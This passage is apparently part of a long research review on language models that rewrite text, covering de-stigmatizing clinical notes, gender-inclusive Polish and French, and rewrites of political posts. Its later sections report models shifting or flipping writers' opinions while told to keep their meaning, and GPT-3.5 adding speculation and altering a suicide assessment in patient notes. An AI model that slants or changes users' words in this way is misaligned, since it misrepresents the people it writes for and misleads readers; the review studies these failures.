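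Stigmatizing language lowered the treatment scores of all nine models. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a statistically significant change, and adding more increased the effect. Language expressing doubt lowered scores the most. Scores fell furthest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because no laboratory test confirms it and the treatment decision depends heavily on whether the patient's account seems believable.

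The patient's race, gender, age and name had far less influence than the wording. These models would have done fairly well on a common fairness test that changes only the patient's race and checks whether the answer changes. But they could still recommend less treatment for Black patients in practice if clinicians express more doubt in those patients' notes.

The models also completed a questionnaire about their attitudes toward the patient, with questions about respect, empathy and whether he was likely to ignore medical advice. Scores fell for every model and every condition. Huang and colleagues conclude that stigma damages a model's underlying representation of the patient, but a questionnaire cannot show that. Some questions also partly test reading, because a model given a note that lists several refused treatments can reasonably predict that the patient will refuse another.

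### Cleaning the note before deciding

Huang and colleagues tested rewriting with the model whose treatment choices had changed most for each medical condition: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia. Each model received definitions of doubt, blame and maligning, along with instructions to rewrite the note neutrally, keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. It then chose a treatment based on its own rewrite.

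The researchers compared rewriting the note first with a simpler remedy, which was to leave the note unchanged and raise the model's reasoning setting so that it reasoned longer before answering. Longer reasoning reduced the effect of the stigmatizing language but did not remove it, and it helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases rose. With Gemini and the cirrhosis note, the benefit almost disappeared at the highest levels. Rewriting did worse than longer reasoning, and neither method improved the attitude scores much.

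Huang and colleagues infer that models have trouble identifying stigmatizing language even though it still influences them. This is plausible, since a word like "refused" can read as a neutral report, but the experiment did not test it directly. The researchers did not ask the models to mark stigmatizing phrases, and they do not report checking the rewrites for leftover stigma or lost facts. The rewrites may have kept words such as "noncompliant", which would support the researchers' explanation, or they may instead have dropped clinical details that the decision depended on.

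A third possibility is that the rewrites were good but could not restore the neutral decision. Huang and colleagues held the objective measurements constant, so they attribute the whole difference between the paired notes to wording. But these examples show that other information in the notes does differ.

| Stigmatizing note | Neutral note | Faithful rewrite (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | Has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and usually needs opioids for them in the emergency department | Is dependent on opioids and often comes to the emergency department |
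| "no-showed for his last PCP appointment" | Had difficulty getting to a recent primary care appointment | Did not attend his last primary care appointment |
| "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | Often takes more oxycodone than prescribed and runs out early |
| "skeptical of" two hepatitis vaccines | "has questions about" the vaccines | Has doubts about two hepatitis vaccines |

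A model that obeyed the ban on additions could not supply the number of pain crises or the reason the patient missed his appointment, so the neutral note is not a fair reference rewrite. A clinician might also make more cautious decisions after reading a faithful rewrite than after reading the neutral note, even if stigma played no part.

The choice of models limits the result further. Because the test used only one model per condition, it can't show whether the problem was a weakness in Gemini or a difficulty in the cirrhosis note. It also left out GLM, which might have rewritten the notes better, since its treatment choices had changed least. Huang and colleagues had each model rewrite its own notes because they considered a second model impractical for hospitals, but an experiment with a different rewriter would help locate the problem. If DeepSeek still chose less treatment after reading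 a clinician's careful rewrite, the problem would be in its decision or the remaining facts. If its choices returned to normal, the problem would be in its own rewriting.

Unlike the word-overlap scores in the Wikipedia tests, judging a rewrite by later decisions doesn't penalize harmless rewording. But it can reward overcorrection. Suppose a rewrite deleted the sentence about running out of oxycodone early. The model would have less reason for caution and might choose a stronger painkiller, which would raise the score even though the note had lost a fact. Somebody would have to compare the rewrite with the original note to catch the deletion.

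### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Many clinicians now start their notes from a draft that software writes after listening to the appointment. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* compares 66,297 sections of such drafts from outpatient clinics in Irvine, California, with the versions that clinicians approved. The researchers searched both for 251 terms listed as stigmatizing. At least one appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the approved versions.

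Clinicians removed at least one listed term from 3,307 of the 14,207 drafts that contained any, or 23.2%. They added at least one new term to 5,453 of all 66,297 sections, or 8.2%. Additions affected more sections than removals did, although their percentage is lower because it is calculated over all sections.

"Control" and "believes", which are often harmless, together account for 52% of all matches in the drafts. "Control" occurs in ordinary phrases such as "blood pressure control", and Huang and colleagues use "believes" in their neutral notes. The list also includes "failure", which would match "heart failure", and "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease. "Declined" is listed too, but *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) gives "declined the procedure" as an example of acceptable wording. A clinician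 who changed "refused" to "declined" would make the note more respectful but add a listed term.

The result still holds without the two most common words, "control" and "believes". Clinicians added 7,253 listed terms and removed 4,014 in the study's totals. Excluding those two words, they added 5,941 and removed 2,294, so the imbalance grows. The two totals may count repeated words differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

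Some of the additions look more serious. Clinicians added "apparently" 853 times, although it was not among the 30 most common terms in the drafts. They added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and added "poor historian", a label for a patient who gives an unclear medical history, 11 times. Even these additions need context, because "apparently had surgery as a child" may express honest uncertainty about old records, and a clinician may add a refusal that the software missed.

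The choice of terms also determines how common stigmatizing language appears to be. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (2022) found it in about 1 in 40 hospital admission notes. Chen and colleagues cite another study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note.

### Models that read the surrounding sentence

A language model can use context to tell a "junky" cough from an insult, which a word list cannot do. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to recognize stigmatizing language about substance use in intensive care notes. The trained model scored 0.97 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.68 for a keyword search. On a harder set, in which every note contained a suspicious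 term and only context could show whether it was stigmatizing, the model scored 0.90 and the keyword search 0.34.

The model's score then fell to 0.76 on 288,130 notes from another health system, only 0.72% of which were labeled stigmatizing. It scored 0.98 on a sample from that system with equal numbers of stigmatizing and harmless notes. The drop therefore came less from unfamiliar writing than from the rarity of stigmatizing notes, which raises the share of false alarms, as it would on Wikipedia.

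When Sethi and colleagues asked the model to explain 93 of its false alarms, it reversed its verdict in 45 cases. They see this as useful flexibility, but it would be awkward in a hospital, where a clinician who asked why a note was flagged would often see the model withdraw the warning. An addiction specialist also found that 10 of the 93 notes were stigmatizing, so their original labels were wrong.

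Training for one specialty may not carry over to another. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained a medical text model on notes about childbirth. It scored 0.96 on similar notes but below 0.70 on discharge notes from other specialties at a different hospital. A word with a clinical meaning in one field can be a judgment in another. But both the hospital and the specialty changed, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

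Landi and colleagues also looked for "privileging" language, which describes a patient positively and may convey favoritism. Four people with medical training rated a list of terms and agreed 80% of the time on whether a term was stigmatizing, but only 48% on whether it was privileging. Replacing "demanding" with "pleasant" in a rewrite would introduce a new distortion, and reviewers might not agree that it was one.

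Models without special training vary more. Chen and colleagues gave general-purpose models instructions and 32 labeled examples, and the best scored 0.90. A model trained on 3,543 labeled sentences scored 0.93. Xavier and colleagues tested small Llama models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Their most accurate setup caught 94.1% of the stigmatizing notes but cleared only 47.4% of the harmless ones. It could wrongly flag phrases such as "controlled diabetes", the kind of mistake a word list makes. Without examples, the smallest model cleared nearly every harmless note but caught as little as 2% of the stigmatizing ones.

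The results from Chen and colleagues are some evidence that models can recognize stigma. However, their test was easier than rewriting a whole note, because every sentence contained a suspicious term and the model only had to judge how the writer had used it. A model might pass that test and still overlook the same phrase among twenty others.

### Posts about drug use: respect in the writer's own voice

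An earlier study, *Words Matter* (Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2024), found that removing more stigma could mean losing more of the message. The team searched four Reddit forums, two of them for doctors and nurses, for posts about people who use drugs. They found 3,207 posts with stigmatizing language and rewrote 1,649 in which the stigma targeted other people rather than the writer.

The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 three prompts. The basic prompt asked for a version of the post without stigma. The informed prompt also explained four components of stigma: labeling people, stereotyping them, separating them from everyone else and discriminating against them. The third prompt added a description of the writer's style, including emotional tone, punctuation and sentence length. Five reviewers then compared the six versions of each of 110 posts. The table shows how often each GPT-4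 version came first.

| GPT-4 prompt | Best overall | Least stigma | Most faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 40 | 2 |
| Informed | 24 | 7 | 33 |
| Informed, with the writer's style | 37 | 18 | 49 |

The basic prompt removed the most stigma but almost never produced the most faithful version. One writer called decriminalizing drugs "a dangerous and dumb idea". The basic rewrite called it "a complex and controversial topic that merits a thoughtful discussion", which removed the writer's opposition to the policy even though that opposition insulted no one.

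Adding the writer's style improved the balance, but not reliably. In an example that Bouzoubaa and colleagues present as successful, the writer said of people who start using drugs that "you usually end up dead", and the rewrite changed this to "the outcomes are often heartbreaking". "Usually" may exaggerate the danger, but the rewrite no longer mentions death. "Some people die" would be a better correction because it removes the exaggeration and still states the risk.

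The researchers also used software that counts words by category to compare the originals with the best system's rewrites, and found no significant differences in average style. These averages are a poor check on individual facts, since a rewrite can remove the word "dead" from a post without changing its overall tone. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now old, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest, but a medical note involves the same choice between softening a risk and stating it.

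### When a softer note hides something

*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) examines how such softening affects clinical meaning. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to rewrite 63 psychiatric notes in plain, empathetic language for patients. The prompt limited the model to information and judgments stated explicitly in the note. Psychiatrists then compared the versions for a sample of 20 notes and counted 134 errors, an average of 6.7 per note.

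Speculation accounted for 55 of the errors and appeared in 19 of the 20 notes. One note recorded that the patient's regular doctor was going on vacation, and GPT-3.5 added that this "may impact their ongoing care". It also changed "supportive conversation" to "a compassionate conversation", which describes the clinician more warmly than the record does.

GPT-3.5 made a more dangerous change when it rewrote "No suicidality" to say that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". The original gives the psychiatrist's assessment of thoughts, intentions and behavior, while the rewrite covers only thoughts that the patient has expressed. The next clinician might conclude that nobody had assessed the rest.

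The error count should be treated with caution because the psychiatrists' agreement fell slightly below the usual standard for reliable coding, and because the rewrites were meant to be both simpler and more empathetic. Some mistakes were unrelated to softening, such as when GPT-3.5 misread a code for package size as an instruction to take a drug three times a day. A current model would probably make fewer such errors.

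Even notes written by experts can lose clinical information, so a better model would not solve every problem. In the stigmatizing cirrhosis note by Huang and colleagues, the patient "appears fatigued and irritable". The neutral note keeps "fatigued" but omits "irritable". Calling a patient irritable can disparage their character, but irritability can also be an early sign that liver disease is affecting the brain. A careful rewrite would record the behavior and when it began.

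The same pair of notes shows that removing doubt about a patient's statement can make it read as established fact. The patient "claims" to have been abstinent from alcohol for 18 months in the stigmatizing version, but "has remained abstinent" in the neutral one. Abstinence can matter in a transplant evaluation, so the next clinician needs to know whether the information came from the patient or from a test. "Reports 18 months without alcohol" gives the source without suggesting that he is lying.

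The word "refuses" causes a similar difficulty. In the stigmatizing sickle cell note, the patient "refuses to wear his oxygen mask", while in the neutral note he "is not tolerating" it. A patient who finds the mask painful may need a different mask, but one who has decided against oxygen needs a conversation about the risk. A rewriter given only "refuses" cannot determine which description is right.

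A respectful note sometimes has to be longer. Wilfand and Grubbs argue that "noncompliant" can hide the reasons for a patient's decision, such as the cost of a drug, caring for a relative or an earlier bad experience with doctors. "Did not take his tablets this month because he could not afford them" is more respectful than "noncompliant" and more useful, because it identifies a problem that someone might solve. But a model can write that sentence only if the reason is already in the record, and otherwise someone has to ask the patient.

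Patients and clinicians may also disagree about which version is respectful. *From Context to Care* (Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter, 2025) argues that no single wording is correct for everyone. One example is a note saying that a patient uses tobacco in cultural ceremonies and has received advice about the dangers of smoking. The note contains no stigmatizing term, but a reader could take it to treat a cultural practice as a health problem. Removing the mention of the advice would avoid that implication, but it would also delete the record of what the clinician told the patient.

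Automatic checks could encourage such deletions. Chen and colleagues warn that clinicians may leave out relevant details to avoid being flagged. A note that left out that the patient often runs out of oxycodone early would pass a check against any word list, and a model that read only that note would find nothing to correct.

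## Gendered wording: rewrites checked against language rules

Much gendered wording has a known alternative, such as "firefighter" for "fireman", so researchers can list in advance which words a rewrite should change. They can then count the changes a model missed and the ones it made needlessly. A list isn't enough to decide whether a patient "refuses" an oxygen mask or can't tolerate it, because that takes knowledge of the patient.

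### Languages that mark gender on most of the sentence

In English, the list covers little more than pronouns and some nouns. In Polish, adjectives and verbs also agree with the gender of the noun, and standard usage is to use the masculine plural for mixed groups, a convention called the generic masculine. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) gives the example "This year's Oscar winners posed on the red carpet". To include women explicitly in that sentence, a Polish writer has to add a feminine form in three places.

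| English | Standard Polish | Feminine form to add |
|---|---|---|
| this year's | tegoroczni | tegoroczne |
| winners | laureaci | laureatki |
| posed | pozowali | pozowały |

Aggarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *MORPHOGEN*, test this kind of agreement in French, Arabic and Hindi. A model receives a sentence spoken by a man or a woman and must rewrite it as if someone of the opposite gender were speaking. Up to seven words may have to change. Some sentences also mention a second person, whose gender must stay the same. One of the scores penalizes both kinds of error:

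score = gendered words changed correctly / (all gendered words + other words that differ from the reference)

Suppose three words should change. If a model changes two of them correctly but also alters a word about the second person, it scores 2 / (3 + 1), or 0.5.

### Teaching a model inclusive Polish

Wróblewska and Żuk want Polish text to name women and men explicitly because they consider fully gender-neutral Polish largely unnatural. Language experts rewrote passages from laws, news reports, parliamentary debates and other texts by hand, producing 23,532 examples for training and 5,278 for testing. The researchers then used instruction tuning, which trains a model further on requests paired with ideal answers.

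Polish writers can include both genders in several ways, such as "laureaci i laureatki" (winners, masculine and feminine), the same pair in reverse order, or the short form "laurea\*ci/tki". Before scoring, a program expands the short forms, removes punctuation and conjunctions, and ignores word order, so all three count as the same answer. This avoids some of the penalties for harmless differences that lowered scores in the Wikipedia and detoxification tests. But it still misses some acceptable answers. For example, the researchers' guidelines allow "medical staff" in place of "doctors and nurses" in official documents, but that wording would not match a reference that names both.

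Precision and recall work much as they did for Wikipedia edits, except that a correct change here usually adds a word. If a model added only "laureatki" to the Oscar sentence, it would have perfect precision but a recall of one third. F1 combines the two. The table shows scores out of 100 for Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Word overlap (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
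| Before tuning | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39.1 |
| Before tuning, with written guidelines | 1.6 | 13.6 | 2.9 | 55.8 |
| After tuning | 63.9 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 95.2 |
| After tuning, with written guidelines | 52.3 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 94.8 |

The untuned model's low word overlap suggests that it reworded passages freely, which would make its precision very low even if it knew the feminine forms. Written guidelines that prohibited paraphrasing helped only a little. After tuning, the model mostly left the rest of the text unchanged, but it still missed 44% of the necessary changes. As in the Wikipedia tests, an unchanged copy would score high on word overlap.

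A contest on the same data produced similar results. *PolEval 2025 Task 2* (Wróblewska, 2025) reports that the winning system, a tuned Qwen model, reached an F1 of 60.4, while an entry that used only prompting reached 7.9. The rules barred closed models, so the contest doesn't show how well the leading commercial systems would do.

Wróblewska points out that inclusive proofreading also requires facts about the world. In her example, "Polish Olympians, including volleyball players, have returned to the country", all the gendered words are masculine. Her corrected version names the women Olympians and then the men, identifying the men as the volleyball players. She justifies this by saying that only women and the men's volleyball team won medals for Poland at the 2024 Paris Games. But a Polish men's rowing crew also won a bronze medal, and the original sentence doesn't mention medals. The correction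 therefore introduces a new distortion, even though all its endings are grammatical.

### Replacing French plurals with collective nouns

*GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) removes gender from French sentences instead of adding feminine forms. It replaces masculine plurals with collective nouns, whose grammatical gender does not depend on who is in the group. For example, "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" (avid readers fund the newspaper) becomes "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal" (the avid readership funds the newspaper). The new noun is singular, so the article, adjective and verb have to change too.

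The researchers compiled a dictionary of 315 collective nouns and wrote reference rewrites for 500 sentences from Wikipedia and the European Parliament's proceedings. The rule-based version of GeNRe finds a plural noun listed in the dictionary, replaces it with the collective noun and adjusts the words that depend on it. The researchers also trained two small models, T5 and M2M100, on the rule-based version's output, and tested three prompts on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024.

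The table shows the word error rate, averaged over the two collections. This rate is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn a rewrite into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference.

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original sentence, unchanged | 12.5% |
| Rule-based version | 3.9% |
| T5 | 5.5% |
| M2M100 | 5.4% |
| Claude, choosing the collective noun itself | 12.3% |
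| Claude, given the noun from the dictionary | 4.4% |
| Claude, correcting the rule-based version's grammar | 10.1% |

When Claude chose its own nouns, its rewrites scored about the same as the unchanged text, partly because the measure counts any noun that differs from the reference as an error. But some of Claude's choices were wrong, as when it changed a king's debt to the merchants of Lübeck into a debt "to the business". When Claude only had to correct grammar, it sometimes undid the neutralization, for example by turning a hidden "rebellion" back into masculine "rebels".

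The rule-based version made 169 grammatical errors, mostly in adjectives and verbs. T5 made 143, so it had learned to repair some of the mistakes in its training data. M2M100 made 163 and also changed the name of a Russian assembly, the Zemski Sobor, to "Nebski".

Collective nouns also cause problems of meaning, because a group is not interchangeable with its members. A writer can refer to "one of the authors" but not to "one of the authorship". Annotators often disagreed about when a collective noun stopped making sense, and on the parliamentary sentences they initially agreed on only 27% of these judgments. A fixed list of replacements makes it easier to check that a word has changed, but not whether the new sentence still means the same thing.

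Some of the masculine plurals may not have needed correcting. In one example that Doyen and Todirascu gave Claude as a model answer, a church official proposes dispersing "les religieux" to other houses of their order, and the rewrite replaces "les religieux" with "the convent". Members of a Catholic religious house are normally all men or all women, so the masculine plural probably meant men. The rewrite removed accurate information and made the sentence stranger.

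### Three scores and their average

A 2026 contest covered English, German, Spanish, Tamil and Kannada. The organizers' announcement, *Gender Inclusive Language Generation* (2026), asks for inclusive text that preserves meaning and fluency. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, describe the scoring from a participant's side. A model judge rated each system on three components, and human experts checked some of the ratings:

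- how well the rewrite removed assumptions about gender
- how neutral its wording was
- its quality and relevance, which covers both fluency and preserved meaning

The overall score is the average of the three. The first row of the table below gives the English results of Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, who came third of nine. The second row is invented.

| System | Assumptions removed | Neutral wording | Quality and relevance | Average |
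|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Invented system that erases relevant gender | 100 | 100 | 40 | 80 |

The two systems have the same average, although the second often loses the meaning. Two of the three components reward removing gender, and the third combines preserved meaning with fluency. Multiplying the scores, as the detoxification contests did, would put the first system ahead, 0.51 to 0.40. Oddly, a real system received exactly 80 on all three components. The judge may have formed one general impression instead of assessing each quality separately.

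No component separately counts needless changes either, although Rajendran, Ramkumar and Malarselvi (2026), in *Igniters@LTEDI 2026*, trained their entry to make minimal edits.

In the contest's other task, systems had to answer sexist statements politely and persuasively. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan's system scored about 85 for politeness and for coherence but 65 for quality and relevance, a serious weakness that isn't apparent from its average of 78. Given "Boys are careless", it produced "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility", which removes the gender stereotype only by extending the insult to everyone.

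### When gender is the point

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that can lead a model to overcorrect. The model must neutralize every noun, pronoun or name that refers to a man or a woman "without changing the meaning of the sentence", but often no rewrite can meet both requirements.

| Version | Text (all invented) |
|---|---|
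| Original | Chairman Ana Ruiz is the first woman to hold the post. |
| Good rewrite | Chair Ana Ruiz is the first woman to hold the post. |
| Overcorrection | Chair A. Ruiz is the first person to hold the post. |

The last version leaves out the point of the sentence, and it is false if men held the post before Ruiz. Counting the changes would expose the problem. The overcorrection includes the good rewrite's single change plus two others, so it has perfect recall but a precision of one third.

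The researchers used this prompt to build a dataset, not to edit published text. But anyone who later used such rewrites as references would be rewarding models for the same erasure.

Quotations cause trouble here too, as they did in the Wikipedia and news tests.

| Version | Text (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Original | A fireman testified that the chief had told her, "This is a job for men." |
| Good rewrite | A firefighter testified that the chief had told her, "This is a job for men." |
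| Overcorrection | A firefighter testified that the chief had told them, "This is a job for people." |

"Fireman" is the reporter's word, so an editor can change it. The chief's remark is evidence of discrimination, and so is the fact that he made it to a woman. The overcorrection hides both and attributes to him a harmless statement he never made.

The Polish guidelines allow edits only to exclusionary expressions, but they don't exempt quotations. Both the Polish and French collections include parliamentary proceedings, so some of their reference rewrites change what politicians said. Such edits may be useful practice for drafting a new speech, but they would falsify an official transcript.

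Existing test sets include only some of the unbiased controls that these examples require. In one Polish passage about a piano jury, the reference adds feminine forms for a group of Polish pianists but keeps the masculine noun for Emanuel Ax and the feminine one for Bella Davidovich. A model that neutralized either noun would lose precision, but the study doesn't score such cases separately. Every sentence in the GeNRe test contains a plural from the dictionary, so the test can't measure how often the system would alter text that needs no change. The second person in some *MORPHOGEN* sentences is a kind of control, but that task switches gender instead of neutralizing it.

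*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), a translation test, comes closest to a full set of controls. It has models translate English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. Some sentences leave a person's gender open, while others state it and require the translation to keep it. Models could recognize when neutral wording was appropriate but could not produce it consistently. None of these tests reports separate results for quotations or for sentences about someone being the first woman in a role.

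### A correction or a contested norm

Supporters of inclusive forms argue that the generic masculine misleads readers. Doyen and Todirascu cite a German experiment in which people asked to name a celebrity in some field were more likely to name a man if the question used the generic masculine. They also cite studies showing that reminding people that the form includes everyone did not remove the bias. Wróblewska adds that the Council of Europe encourages its members to eliminate sexist language, and that Polish government communications increasingly call a woman minister "ministra" instead of "minister".

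Opponents reply that the masculine plural already includes women by convention, so there is no error to correct. Some object mainly to the new spellings. The Académie française, which publishes the official dictionary of French, argued in 2017 that these spellings make text confusing to read and harder to teach. In 2024, Bavaria banned the German gender star, an asterisk before the feminine ending, in its schools and state offices. A writer may also avoid such forms because readers associate them with a political position, so adding them could change the text's apparent stance.

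Supporters of inclusive wording also disagree about which forms to use. Paired forms make women visible but leave out people who are neither women nor men, whom neutral forms include. Doyen and Todirascu chose neutral wording partly because French speakers find it less contentious than altered spellings. They acknowledge recent research suggesting that it also does less to counter the male bias, although nobody has tested collective nouns specifically.

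The experiments are good evidence that the generic masculine brings men to mind, but they don't show which replacement a writer should use or whether an editor may impose one. A model's score against a single set of references measures how well the model follows the convention the researchers chose. *Glitter* (Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem for translation into German by giving each English passage three professional translations, one with neutral rewording, one with gender stars, and one with the newer ending "-ens". Publishers could then test a model against the convention they use.

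## Opinion posts: changes of meaning in rewrites meant to preserve it

Language models tend to make certain changes to any text they edit, biased or not. Someone who asks for a more polished post may get back a different tone or even a different opinion. A rewrite meant to remove bias will probably contain the same changes alongside the correction. Researchers can use a list of gendered words to check whether a model made the changes they wanted, but not to identify the changes it would have made anyway.

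Suppose a model removes an insult from a post against gun control, and the new version also sounds less opposed to gun control. The model may have mistaken the opinion for bias, or it may shift every post on the subject in this way. A tester can find out which by asking the same model to improve similar posts without mentioning bias, since comparing the original with the rewrite isn't enough to tell.

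Unlike unbiased controls, the posts in such a test can be as angry or one-sided as their writers liked, because the model only has to improve the writing without changing the opinion.

### Posts on 13 contested topics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on two everyday tasks. In one, the model improved a Twitter post about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. In the other, it turned a one-sentence argument from the web into a post. The arguments covered abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms.

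The standing instructions told each model to keep "the user's voice and meaning" and to write two or three sentences. The researchers worded each request three ways. For the Twitter posts, they asked the model to improve the post, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version. Each model answered each version five times, so it produced 15 rewrites of each text. The main results pool all three versions, including the request for an "engaging" post, which may encourage a bolder opinion.

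The researchers gave each text a stance score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Five programs each converted the text into numbers, as in the similarity score for toxic posts, and compared these with the averages for texts that people had labeled as in favor and as against. The final score is a weighted average of the five results. The shift is the rewrite's score minus the original's.

One writer joked that wanting a better world "makes me ugly" and added the tag "#feminist". The post scored 0.704. A Llama model from Meta rewrote it as a proud declaration that being a vocal advocate for equality makes the writer "unapologetically beautiful", which scored 0.965, a shift of +0.261. The rewrite keeps the writer's position but loses the irony.

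### Which way the posts moved

The models mostly moved posts in similar directions. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the pattern as favoring gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and opposing atheism and the death penalty.

The apparent liberal slant doesn't hold for every topic. Google's Gemma 12B made posts more favorable to Trump as well as to Clinton. Part of the pattern may be a tendency to make posts more positive about their subject, whatever it is.

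The main analysis leaves out rewrites that took the opposite side from the original, because few people would publish a post that contradicts their view. Tsirtsis and colleagues counted these flips separately. For each topic, the table shows the share of rewrites that flipped in the more common direction. That direction was from against to in favor for the first three topics, and from in favor to against for the last two.

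| Model | Feminism | Climate change | Gun control | Atheism | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 61% | 57% | 32% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemma 27B | 51% | 54% | 15% | 14% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 52% | 47% | 28% | 17% | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 42% | 37% | 22% | 11% | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | 59% | 50% | 32% | 19% | 23% |
| Qwen 8B | 30% | 22% | 18% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen 32B | 36% | 29% | 15% | 8% | 15% |
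| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 19% | 37% | 4% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% | 15% | 21% | 2% | 11% |

The highest figure is for Gemma 12B on feminism. It turned 60.8% of posts against feminism into posts that scored as supporting it, and 0.4% of supportive posts into opposing ones. On these five topics, no model flipped more than 6.4% of posts in the less common direction. The climate figures come from about two dozen posts on each side, because the collection has few posts that deny climate change.

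Some flips are obvious without any score. One writer used the words "SO ALARMING" and the tag "#climatechangehoax" to mock a United Nations post about cracking ice. Ministral, from the French company Mistral, missed the sarcasm and produced a sincere warning tagged "#ClimateAction". Missed sarcasm doesn't explain another case, in which the original cheered someone on with the tag "#AbortionIsMurder". Llama 8B kept the cheering and changed the tag to "#ProChoice".

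The researchers also asked models to write their own statement on each topic and scored it the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the shift it introduced was .41, so stated opinions account for roughly a sixth of the variation in the shifts. On atheism, the models' own statements were favorable, but their edits generally shifted posts against it. A developer who tested only a model's stated opinions would get a poor idea of how it edits other people's posts.

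### How far to trust the stance score

The score matched human labels on 86.6% of the Twitter posts and 90.1% of the arguments. Among the Twitter topics, it was least accurate on feminism (81.6%), where the most posts flipped. The researchers used only originals that the programs had classified correctly, but a program can still misclassify the rewrite. They measured accuracy on human-written texts, and they suggest using human raters as a next step.

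Random errors would produce flips in both directions, so they can't explain such lopsided results, but a systematic error might. If most posts against feminism in the collection are rude and most posts in favor are cheerful, a politer version of a rude post could score as more favorable without any change of opinion. One published example shows how this can happen. A writer asked Hillary Clinton to stop sending emails but promised to vote for her anyway. Qwen 32B's rewrite has much the same meaning but more enthusiasm, and the score rose from 0.718 to 0.984.

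Evidence also suggests that the score tracks opinion. When the researchers told Gemma 12B that it held conservative or liberal views, its edits shifted as expected. Support for Clinton rose and support for Trump fell as the instruction became more liberal.

Most of the models are small, and the largest of the eight with openly available weights has 70 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't predict how many posts a model flips, since the larger Llama flipped fewer posts on feminism than the smaller one but the larger Qwen flipped more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model, was among the most faithful, but it still turned about a fifth of posts against feminism or gun control into supportive ones. The study doesn't cover the strongest current models, which may do better still.

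### Separating flattening from slant

A model can change opinions in two ways that an average shift confuses. It can pull everyone toward a common position, which is flattening, and that position can favor one side, which is slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues give a simple formula that separates them:

y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Here ν is the neutral point, the one stance that the model leaves unchanged, and m is the weight on the writer's own stance. If m is 0.8, the rewrite's stance is 80% the writer's and 20% the neutral point. The table applies the formula to two writers with stances of 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.55. All the values are invented.

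| Editing habit | m | ν | 0.2 becomes | 0.9 becomes | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | any | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Flattening only | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Flattening and slant | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Exaggeration | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

In the third row, the opponent gains 0.10 and the supporter loses 0.04. Both move toward 0.7, but the opponent moves more, having started further away. The gap between them shrinks from 0.70 to 0.56, which is m times the old gap. The slant is the rise in their average, (1 − m)·(ν − 0.55), or 0.03.

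The second row would pass any test that measured only the average, although both writers have lost part of what they wanted to say. The model might even score well on a test of debiasing, because a judge who rates how neutral a text sounds will tend to prefer both new versions. To tell overcorrection from correction, a researcher would have to report the change separately for each side and compare it with the change the same model makes when asked only to polish the text.

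The paper restricts m to values between 0 and 1, which excludes the exaggeration in the last row. It uses the straight line mainly for its mathematical results, while its simulations use curves fitted to the real edits. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, where simulated users respond to one another's edited posts, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of editing. University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* presents this as a way to steer public opinion, but nobody measured a change in real people's opinions.

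### What human readers noticed

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, relied on people instead of a classifier. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from one of those three responses, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which came from a model.

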